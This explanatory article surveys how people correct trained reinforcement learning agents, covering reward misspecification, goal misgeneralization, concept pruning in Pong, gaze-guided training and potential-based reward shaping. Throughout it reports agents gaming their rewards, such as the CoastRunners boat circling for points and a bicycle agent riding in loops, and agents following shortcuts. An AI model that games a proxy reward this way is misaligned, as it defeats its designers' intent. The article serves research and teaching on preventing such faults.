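# How human experts correct trained agents, and how their reward signals are combined with the environment's

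## What is there to correct in a trained agent, and how can a person correct it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a game, a simulator or a robot's workspace. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. This requires no examples of correct behaviour, but training relies entirely on the rewards and the situations in which the agent earned them. An agent can therefore earn high rewards and still do the wrong thing, and researchers have developed several ways for a person to correct it.

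### The basic terms

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes of eight by eight cells, each containing a coloured object. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the walls, the object and the agent's own position, which the agent receives as an image. The *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. The *environment reward* is +1 for a move that reaches the object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other move. An episode also ends after 200 moves if the agent has not reached the object. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

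Training aims to maximize the *return*, the total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once per step. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Suppose the agent stands in an open corridor two cells to the left of the object, and γ is 0.9. Moving right twice gives a return of −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Moving left once and then right three times gives −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.458.

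The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For a policy that heads straight for the object, Q in this corridor is 0.8 for "right" and 0.458 for "left". A network that estimates these values is called a *critic*, and many current methods train a policy and a critic together.

The agent receives the same +1 for arriving whether its policy responds to the object's shape, its colour or its usual place in the maze.

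### A wrong reward

The best-known case of a bad reward comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, on which OpenAI trained an agent (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

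The score in this game was a *proxy reward*, one that only approximates what the designer wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition for when such a proxy is misspecified. Let r be the reward that captures the designer's aim, r̂ the reward as written, and J_r(π) the expected return of policy π as measured by r. Then r̂ is misspecified if

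J_r(best policy under r̂) < J_r(best policy under r).

In words, an agent that perfectly optimises the written reward does worse, by the designer's standard, than it could have done. *Reward hacking* is the resulting behaviour, in which the agent earns a high proxy reward by acting in ways the designer does not want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a broader condition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Under this condition, reward hacking can begin well before the agent reaches an optimum.

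Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many cases to people misjudging how small rewards add up over a long episode. Their example is also a racing agent that loops through checkpoints for points. In other cases, the designer fails to predict which actions will yield the most reward, for instance because the simulator has a bug.

### A shortcut

In the video game CoinRun, the reward was specified correctly. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the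 level.

A *shortcut* is this kind of reliance on a feature that accompanied success in training but is not what the task is about. The literature mostly calls this *goal misgeneralization*, which Langosco and colleagues define by its symptoms: in a changed environment, the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one it was trained on. They expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real goal or comes up more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and there were twice as many chests as keys in training. When keys later outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including those it had no use for.

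Counting coins is a poor way to detect the fault, because an agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. In the replication that *CoinRun* (2023) reports, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference.

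Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, yet the agent walked through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy had learned "move right" and the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall", so a person correcting such an agent may have to correct two shortcuts.

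Seeing its reward while it acts may not help an agent correct its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner who knew that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative rewards, even though its observations included those rewards.

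Langosco and colleagues point out that the score helps to tell the two faults apart. An agent with a wrong reward scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas an agent with a shortcut scores poorly once the situation has changed. Looking at the score could not have revealed the boat's fault, and it could have revealed the CoinRun agent's fault only in levels where the coin had moved.

### Why the remedies differ

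Training on more race tracks would not have fixed the boat's behavior. If the points work the same way on every track, varied training makes the agent better at finding places like the lagoon, where it can score without finishing the race. When the reward is wrong, a person has to change the objective.

In CoinRun, by contrast, rewriting the reward function can't help as long as the coin lies at the right-hand end of every training level. "Run right" and "run to the coin" then pick the same actions, so they collect the same return under any reward function. The designer can separate them by adding a level where they lead to different places, or can remove the input on which the shortcut depends.

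Few such levels were needed in CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as its cue until that region was quite large. Longer episodes helped in a similar way in an experiment by Shah and colleagues, whose agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, the agent kept gathering shields when no monsters were left. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered that situation and behaved properly.

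*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves why training can fail to correct a wrong goal when few levels expose it. Suppose that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that the shortcut and the true goal require different behavior in a share α of the training levels, and that training stops within ε of the best possible average return. A policy that always follows the shortcut loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each exceptional one, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, that policy counts as fully trained. For example, if one level in a thousand is exceptional, the average loss is at most 0.001.

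The theorem shows only that the shortcut can survive. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, which gives priority to the exceptional levels. Their guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. If the designer never thought about the rare cases, the reward may be wrong there, and the agent then has both faults.

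In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) corrected each fault differently. One agent played Pong by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, so they removed one of its inputs. In the game Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more reward than rescuing the captive joey, so they added a reward for getting closer to the joey.

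### Ways of acting on the agent

A person can correct a trained agent in other ways besides removing an input or adding a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies human feedback largely by what it requires of the person giving it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) classifies it by the part of the learning algorithm it changes. The table combines the two classifications.

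| What the person does | What the person must know | What it changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an input (*concept pruning*) | Which features the task needs and which only accompany success; the inputs must be readable to a human | The information that reaches the policy. The reward stays as it was |
| Writes a reward | How to express good behaviour in measurable quantities, and how the new term adds up over an episode | The reward function |
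| Approves or disapproves | Whether the behaviour just seen was good, though not how to do better | The reward, the estimated action values or the choice of actions, depending on the method |
| Names a better action (*corrective action*) | A near-optimal action for that state | The policy directly, or which actions the agent tries out |
| Takes over control (*takeover*) | How to perform the task, and when to step in | The experience from which the agent learns and, in some methods, its rewards or action values |
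| Compares two behaviours | Which of the two is better | A reward function that a network learns from the comparisons |

Several of these produce an *expert reward*, an extra reward that a person writes or gives in order to steer the agent. The usual way to use it is addition:

combined reward = environment reward + β × expert reward,

where the weight β sets how much the person's contribution counts. Kaufmann and colleagues mostly deal with a different arrangement, in which human feedback is the only source of the objective and no environment reward remains.

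Methods of correction vary widely in what they demand of the person. Kaufmann and colleagues note that watching and judging is the least demanding, since the person need not be able to do the task; sharing control is more demanding. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that someone who advises on actions should know a near-optimal policy. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, a 2025 survey of robot teaching, recommends comparisons for people who are not experts in the task, and notes that even experts cannot supply a correction in every situation.

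Judgements that take little effort carry less information, though. A comparison shows the learner that one run was better than another, but not why. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this trade-off between richness and efficiency as fundamental, and describes corrections as high in effort and dependent on the evaluator's skill.

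### How a correction can fail

The human signal can introduce a new misspecification. Suppose that, in the maze from the beginning of this section, an expert tries to help the agent by giving it a reward of 1 for every step that ends nearer to the object, with no penalty for steps away from it. With β at 0.2, walking straight to the object from two cells away gives a combined return of 1.18, while stepping back and forth until time runs out gives about 0.05. With β at 1, the returns are 2.7 and about 4.26, so the agent does better by never reaching the object.

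Reward signals that aren't written as formulas can go wrong too. A trainer's approval might mean "this action is good" or "this is better than what you usually do", and learning methods differ in which they assume. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) cites experiments with simulated feedback in which successful convergence depended critically on whether the assumption matched the feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that, because each comparison between runs conveys so little information, a reward model can learn to reward a feature that merely happened to be present in the better run.

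The other risk is that the agent keeps its original shortcut after the correction. Brown and Young trained 96 agents for three million steps on one goal object, then three million on another, and tested which of two objects each agent went for in new mazes. After the second stage, features of the first object still attracted the agents, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents' attraction to it grew stronger, and they valued the new object's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap.

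In these runs, the second stage contained only the new object, so nothing discouraged the agent from going for the old one. The experiment therefore does not test a correction aimed at a known shortcut. It is still evidence against the idea that further training on the right goal will gradually remove a shortcut by itself, and the result for shared features suggests that retraining may work worse if the old cue still leads to reward.

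## How can an expert find a shortcut and take away the input it relies on?

Removing an input is the most direct way to correct a shortcut, because a policy cannot respond to something it never receives. But the expert first has to know which input to remove, and this is hard to find out with most deep reinforcement learning agents. They turn raw pixels into actions through a network whose intermediate steps people can't interpret, so there is no input labelled "opponent" to delete. Delfosse and colleagues had to build their Pong agent differently from the start so that they could correct it.

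### An agent made of readable steps

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer in which every number stands for something a person can name, such as the height of a ball on the screen. Everything the model uses has to pass through that layer. Researchers have mostly used concept bottlenecks to classify images, where the concepts describe single objects. Playing a game also depends on how objects stand in relation to each other, so Delfosse and colleagues put two bottlenecks in a row and called the result Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. The policy then runs

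frames → objects → relations → action.

First, an object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, each with a class ("ball", "player"), its coordinates now and one step earlier, and its size, main colour and orientation. A pretrained vision network could do this, but in the experiments the lists came from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory.

Next, relation functions use the list to compute quantities such as the horizontal or vertical distance between two objects, or an object's speed. A person writes these functions in advance, and training does not change them.

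A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units takes the relations as input and picks the action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains this network on the reward. The network learns well but is as hard to read as any other, so in the last step an algorithm called VIPER distils it into a decision tree that imitates its choices. Each branching point in the tree compares a concept with a threshold, and each path ends in an action. In the game Skiing, for example, one path ends in "right" because the player's signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Anyone who knows that skiers should pass between the flags can check this reason.

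Delfosse and colleagues trained their readable agents, called SCoBots, on nine Atari games, with three random seeds per game and 20 million frames per run. They compared the SCoBots with ordinary deep agents that receive a stack of four images. Before any human guidance, the SCoBots' average scores were at least as high as the deep agents' in eight games and slightly lower in Freeway. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the deep agents 16.4.

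### One decision in Pong

In Pong, two players move their paddles up and down to return a ball. Suppose the ball is moving toward the agent. The extractor lists the coordinates of the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle and the ball. The relation functions use these coordinates to compute, among other things, the vertical distances from the agent's paddle to the ball and to the opponent's paddle.

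In the decision that Delfosse and colleagues traced, the tree used the distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. A rule of this kind would move the agent's paddle up when the opponent's paddle is well above it. A sensible tree would use the distance to the ball.

The agent won games this way because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded object positions every ten frames. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a Pearson correlation of 99.6 percent, so an agent that lines up with the opponent also lines up with the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may explain why the paddle was the more reliable cue.

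### Hiding the opponent, and stopping it

An expert who finds a possible shortcut in a tree still has to test whether the agent relies on it. In a version of Pong where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, the SCoBots, the deep agents and agents trained with DQN, another common algorithm, all dropped to the level of random play. The deep agents have no tree to read, but reading the SCoBots' tree had revealed a fault that they shared.

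An agent might fail this test only because it has never seen a screen without the second paddle. A second version, with a "lazy" opponent, deals with this objection by keeping the opponent visible. The opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, a collection of 50 variations on Atari games, describe how they built it. Their program compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier to tell which way it is moving. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's position in the game's memory to where it was when it hit the ball.

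PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. The lazy version isn't harder for people, who averaged −13.7 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 in the lazy version. It isn't harder to learn either, since agents trained on it from the beginning reached 18.1. The drop therefore comes from what the agents trained on ordinary Pong had learned. They still scored above random play, which scores −20.1, so some of their skill did not depend on the opponent's movement.

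### Why importance maps missed it

The usual tool for inspecting an opaque agent is an *importance map*, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. In Pong, both PPO and DQN agents failed to return the ball once the opponent disappeared, even though their maps had highlighted all three moving objects. An observer looking at those maps would naturally conclude that the agents were following the ball and trying to send it past the opponent.

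The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did affect the output, but that highlighting is consistent with both an agent that copies the opponent and one that aims away from it. The tree shows which of these the agent does, because it gives the relation, the threshold and the resulting action.

Even when a policy is readable, an expert needs to test it to learn which concepts matter, because the most frequent concept may not be the most important. *Prism* (2026) gave a Go-playing agent a concept bottleneck and then tested one concept at a time by replacing the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever that concept was active. The most common concept was active in 33.0 percent of positions, and disrupting it lowered the win rate against the program GnuGo by 9.4 percentage points. Another concept was active in only 15.4 percent of positions, but disrupting it lowered the win rate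 by 48.2 points.

### Removing the concept

Because the SCoBots' inputs have names, an expert can delete them. Delfosse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of concept pruning, with these examples from Pong:

- objects or their properties, such as the score display or the colour values;
- a whole relation function, such as the one that names an object's colour;
- the use of a function on particular objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles;
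- redundant actions, such as pressing "fire", which does nothing in Pong.

To remove the shortcut, they took the opponent out of the object list. The resulting agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for the unpruned ones, and could also play against the invisible opponent. The second result is almost guaranteed, since the two versions look the same to an agent that never receives the opponent's position. The ordinary score is more informative because it shows that the agents learned another way to win without that input.

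Deleting only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation functions, the decision trees got worse in six of the nine games, but the neural versions got significantly worse only in Seaquest. A network can recompute a distance from two sets of coordinates, so one that still received both paddles' positions could recover the deleted distance and keep using the shortcut. The expert therefore has to remove everything from which the network could reconstruct the cue.

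### What pruning costs

In Pong, a player who sees the opponent's position can aim at the undefended part of the screen. The pruned agent can no longer do this. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it wins by returning steep shots that the opponent has difficulty catching. Not seeing the opponent's position doesn't hurt the agent against the built-in opponent, but the agent couldn't adapt its aim against one that could reach steep shots.

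Removing the concepts an expert considers unimportant can evidently help or hurt an agent. In Boxing, guided agents averaged 69.0 and unguided ones 97.1. The pruning had removed the fighters' previous positions, speeds and velocities, so the agent could tell where its opponent was but not how it was moving. This could plausibly explain the lower score, but with three seeds per condition it remains a guess. In Seaquest, the guided agents did better, with 2,411 points against 1,055. Delfosse and colleagues describe no extra reward for either game, whereas in Kangaroo and Skiing they added rewards as well as pruning.

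Pruning also reduces computation, because the agent has fewer relations to calculate at each step. Training in Kangaroo, which has many objects, took about 21 hours without guidance and 6 hours with it.

### What pruning assumes

The method needs a working object extractor. OCAtari is close to perfect because it reads the game's memory, which a robot's camera cannot do. To imitate a weaker extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made OCAtari miss objects 5 percent of the time and shifted positions by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The neural versions of their agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. The team did not report the same test for the decision trees. Object lists also leave out some things that matter, such as the maze walls that an agent has to find its way around in Ms. Pac-Man.

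The policy also has to be readable, and somebody has to read it correctly. In this study, Delfosse and colleagues read it themselves. They pruned the concepts they considered unimportant, and they call the feedback signals they added "simulated". No outside expert had to look at a tree, become suspicious of the paddle distance and work out what to delete. The Pong case is good evidence that pruning works once someone has made the right diagnosis, but it provides little evidence of how often a domain expert would make it.

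Choosing concepts by hand also becomes laborious as their number grows. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe 228 candidate concepts for Pong alone, each a yes-or-no question such as whether the ball is above a certain height. They propose choosing automatically. For any two states s and s′, they measure how much the action values differ:

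D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

A set of concepts is good if it separates states that are far apart in this sense. Its *abstraction error*, ε, is the largest D between two states that it does not separate. Raman and colleagues prove that the best policy limited to those concepts falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². When the discount factor γ is 0.99, this bound is 20,000 times ε, so it is a reason to keep ε small but is far too loose to predict a score.

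In a four-state example from the paper, the states form a ring, the agent can stay or move to either neighbour, and only states 1 and 3 give a reward. If the agent may know only one fact about its state, "the number is even" is a good choice because it separates the rewarding states from the others, and the return is 9.5. "The number is divisible by 3" groups state 1 with states 2 and 4, so the agent misses its best action in state 1 and the return is 9.1.

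The algorithm beat simpler selection rules in four of five tasks when it kept a quarter of the candidate concepts and the program detected each of them perfectly. The margins ranged from 5 percent in Boxing to 159 percent in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The algorithm did poorly in Pong.

Such an algorithm reduces the work of choosing concepts, but it can't be relied on to find a shortcut. It takes its action values from a policy trained in the ordinary environment and compares the states that policy visits. In ordinary Pong the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so a concept about the paddle separates those states almost as well as one about the ball. Someone still has to recognise that the paddle is the wrong cue, or supply situations in which the paddle and the ball don't move together.

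### Marking the relevant part of the image

An opaque network has no list of concepts to prune, but a person can still point out the part of the image that should matter, and training can then discourage the network from responding to the rest. Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020) developed one such method, EXPAND, in *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Every four episodes, a trainer reviews a recording of the agent's play, marks actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the relevant regions of the image. The program then makes several copies of the image with everything outside the boxes blurred.

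The agent is a network that estimates action values and picks the action with the highest one. It learns from the environment reward in the usual way, and also from a feedback loss with three parts:

L_F = λ_A L_A + λ_P L_P + λ_V L_V.

The first part, L_A, makes the values match the trainer's feedback. If the trainer called an action good, the loss is the gap between the highest value in that state and the value of that action. If the trainer called it bad and it still has the highest value, the loss pushes its value below that of the next-best action by a set margin. The second part, L_P, applies the same rule to the blurred copies, since a good action should stay good when irrelevant regions change. The third, L_V, penalises differences between the values for the original image and the values for the blurred copies. Guan and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the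 others, because a network could reduce it to zero by assigning the same values in every state.

In Pong, EXPAND learned a high-quality policy from about 150,000 steps of play. DQN-TAMER, which combines the environment reward with approval and disapproval but uses no boxes, needed around 230,000. EXPAND also needed fewer judgements, just under 40,000 compared with more than 55,000. Even so, at five seconds each, 40,000 judgements would take a person about 55 hours.

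In the experiments, a well-trained agent and a hard-coded program stood in for the human expert. The agent supplied the verdicts and the program drew the boxes. In Pong, the program drew boxes around the ball and both paddles, which marked the opponent's paddle as relevant and gave the learning agent no reason to abandon the shortcut. Guan and colleagues were trying to speed up learning and did not test for shortcuts. Their results show that marking regions can save training time, but not whether it can correct an agent like the one in Pong.

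Leaving the opponent out of the boxes might not have solved the problem either, because a blurred paddle still shows as a smudge at the same height. A network could read the opponent's position from both the clear and the blurred image, give the same values for both, and satisfy the loss while still copying the opponent. Guan and colleagues say that moving the irrelevant objects around would be better, but that they settled for blurring because moving objects can be very difficult even in simulated environments. Concept pruning avoids this weakness because it removes the input completely.

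### Has this gone beyond games?

Correction through named concepts seems to have been tried only in games and simulators. *Prism* used Go, and the most practical task that Raman and colleagues tried was choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient. They also tested having a simulated user fix mistaken concept readings while the agent is running. This can help an agent that misjudges where the ball is, but not one that reads every concept correctly and follows the wrong object.

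Marking regions has progressed further, mainly because researchers found an easier way to collect the marks. An eye tracker records where people look while they perform the task, so nobody has to draw boxes. Most of this work uses *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns to copy recorded human actions without an environment reward. Shortcuts also arise in this setting, and *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving policy whose input includes the brake light on the dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy may learn to brake when the light is on, regardless of the traffic lights.

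Their method adds a loss that pulls the network's activity towards the regions the person looked at. To test it against a known shortcut, they displayed the previous action on the screen in 15 Atari games, which can lead a policy to repeat whatever the person did last. Gaze helped more when this shortcut was available, raising scores over plain imitation by an average of 27.1 percent with the display and 13.0 percent without it. It did not always make up for all of the loss the display caused. In the game Qbert, the display cut plain imitation's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and adding gaze raised it to 5,840. In simulated driving, the gain from gaze was about 8 percent.

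The theory behind the method assumes that irrelevant features do not affect where the expert looks, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that even experts get distracted. Pong poses a further problem because a good player may well glance at the opponent's paddle to choose a shot, and the gaze data would then mark it as relevant, just as EXPAND's boxes did.

By October 2026, researchers had applied the approach to real robots. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people operating a robot by remote control and used an eye tracker to record where they looked on its camera feed. With these recordings they trained *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An extra loss encouraged the model to attend to the places where the operators had looked. The robot needs no gaze data after training. Over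 18 tasks, with 100 attempts per task, the average success rate rose from 48.1 to 58.6 percent.

It is less clear that gaze removed any shortcuts. Half of the attempts took place in altered scenes, with objects moved, recoloured or surrounded by unfamiliar clutter. With gaze, success rose from 40.3 to 50.3 percent in these scenes and from 55.8 to 66.8 percent in familiar ones. The gap between familiar and altered scenes was therefore about as large with gaze (16.5 points) as without it (15.5). If the original models had failed in altered scenes mainly because of shortcuts, and gaze had removed these, the gap should have shrunk. The gain looks more like a general improvement in finding the right object.

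Success also depended heavily on the strength of the human signal. Across six of the tasks, average success was 59.5 percent without gaze, 73.5 percent with a weight of 0.001 on the gaze loss, 58.0 percent with a weight of 0.01, and 38.0 percent with a weight of 10.

Other recent work addresses shortcuts in robot models without asking a person to mark anything. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) trained models on tasks in which a visual cue always matched the instruction. When the two later disagreed, the standard model followed the cue and ignored the instruction. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) corrects a trained policy while it runs, without retraining it. It computes the action probabilities twice, once from the normal image and once with the relevant object masked out, and compares them to favour actions that depend on the object. Something still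 has to identify the object to mask.

In an opaque network, the closest counterpart to concept pruning is editing the network's internal features. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) did this in several vision-language-action models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal activity as a set of separate features. A researcher can then multiply a feature by a number α while the model runs. Zero deletes the feature, a value between zero and one weakens it, and a value above one amplifies it. Unlike the concepts in a SCoBot, these features have no names, so an expert would have to work out which one stood for the opponent's paddle before deleting it.

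## When does adding an expert's reward change which behaviour is best?

Removing an input leaves the reward as it was, so it cannot correct an agent like the boat in CoastRunners, which did exactly what its reward paid for. The expert has to change the objective instead, usually by adding β times an expert reward to the environment reward at every step. Returns are sums of rewards, so the two parts add up separately. If J_env(π) is the environment return of policy π, and J_expert(π) is the expert reward that it collects, discounted in the same way, then

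J_combined(π) = J_env(π) + β × J_expert(π).

The addition can therefore change the ranking of two policies only if they collect different amounts of expert reward.

### A reward that every policy collects equally

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described an extra reward that changes every policy's return by the same amount. The expert gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives

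F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based reward shaping*. To see its effect, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later potential except the last, so the sum collapses like a telescope:

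total extra reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence where it starts, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the episode never ends, γ^T goes to zero, and so does the other term, provided that the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends in a terminal state, the designer has to set the potential there to zero. Either way, all returns from s₀ shift by −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the whole ranking of policies also stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that this holds however the environment responds to actions, so the expert doesn't need to know how the environment works.

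In the maze from the first section, with γ at 0.9 and β at 1, a bonus for every step nearer made stepping back and forth worth more than walking the two cells to the object. Suppose the expert instead sets the potential to minus the distance, so that it is −2 at the start, −1 one cell nearer and 0 at the object. A step nearer from the start then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step back earns −0.8. Walking straight to the object collects 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 in extra reward, and so does stepping back and forth forever. The combined returns are 2.8 for walking straight and 1 for stepping back and forth, a difference of 1.8, the same as without the expert.

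Each round trip earns a little extra reward, 0.38 for the first, but looping brings no advantage because these gains add up to the same 2 that the direct route earns.

The condition on terminal states is easy to overlook. Suppose a level has two exits, each two moves away. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none, but the expert leaves a potential of 5 at the second. Ending there adds 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 to the return, so the exit with no reward becomes the better choice.

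### A head start on the same objective

Potential-based shaping can greatly speed up learning. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long maze has to get there by chance before it learns anything, whereas a good potential rewards progress from the first move. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that an agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't but whose action values start at Φ(s) instead of zero.

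The size of the benefit depends on the potential. An ideal choice is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. Shaping lowers every action value in a state by Φ(s), so with this potential the best action has a value of zero and all worse actions have negative values. These returns are unknown before training, but *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) estimated them from recordings of another controller. In one simulation, the learner controlled a hopping robot without sensing the angle of its thigh joint, which the recorded controller could sense. Such hidden information biases ordinary estimates, so the paper instead used an upper bound that allows for the best returns the untaken actions could have earned. Agents shaped with this bound learned better than unshaped agents and agents shaped with ordinary estimates.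 A poor estimate can slow learning but doesn't change the best policy.

The proof concerns the best policy and does not describe how a neural network learns it. In theory, adding a constant to every potential does not change the ranking of policies. However, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, August 2026), a review, cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which such a shift measurably improved deep reinforcement learning.

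The guarantee also means that shaping cannot fix a reward under which the wrong behaviour is optimal, though it can help an agent that fails to find the optimal behaviour. Multiplying the shaping reward by β only replaces the potential Φ with βΦ, so no choice of β changes the optimum. A potential that rises along the CoastRunners course might help the boat learn to steer, but circling in the lagoon would still earn more reward than finishing.

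Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment. An expert who makes any other change therefore needs further knowledge of the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures to additions without this guarantee. In a 1998 experiment, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect the reward repeatedly. But correcting a flawed reward requires an addition that can change which behaviour is best. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more reward than rescuing the joey, so only such an addition can make the rescue worthwhile, though it can also make some third behaviour the best.

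### Choosing the weight

Suppose a trained agent follows an unwanted policy that earns 100 in environment reward and nothing from the expert. The intended policy earns 60 from the environment and 10 from the expert. A third policy only farms the expert reward, earning 20 of it and nothing from the environment. The combined returns depend on β:

| Policy | Environment | Expert | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 7 |
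|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 100 | 0 | **100** | 100 | 100 |
| Intended | 60 | 10 | 90 | **110** | 130 |
| Farming | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 | **140** |

The intended policy beats the unwanted one when 60 + 10β > 100, so β must be above 4. It beats farming when 60 + 10β > 20β, so β must be below 6. The correction therefore works when β is between 4 and 6. Below 4 the unwanted policy is still best, and above 6 farming is best.

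If farming earns 30 instead of 20, the intended policy beats it only when 60 + 10β > 30β, which requires β below 3. Since β must also be above 4, no weight makes the intended policy best. The unwanted policy is best up to β = 3.33, and farming is best above that. Once farming earns 25 or more, no workable weight is left, so the expert would have to redesign the reward rather than tune β.

In the maze, the environment reward was already right, so the weight β needs no lower limit, and the faulty bonus for steps towards the object does no harm as long as β stays below about 0.54. An expert who only wants to speed up learning can therefore choose a small weight to be safe, but one who wants to overrule a faulty environment reward needs a weight large enough to correct it.

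In practice the expert doesn't have this table. The expert can easily measure the unwanted policy's returns, because the agent already follows that policy. The farming policy, which determines the upper limit, is harder to anticipate because it may emerge only after training on the combined reward begins.

### Why an addition cannot merely settle ties

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an agent can use any policy, including ones that choose at random, an expert's addition cannot break ties in the environment reward without reversing its ranking of some other pair of policies. The theorem covers rewards that distinguish between at least some policies. Unless two such rewards rank all policies identically, they put some pair in opposite orders, which the paper calls being *hackable*.

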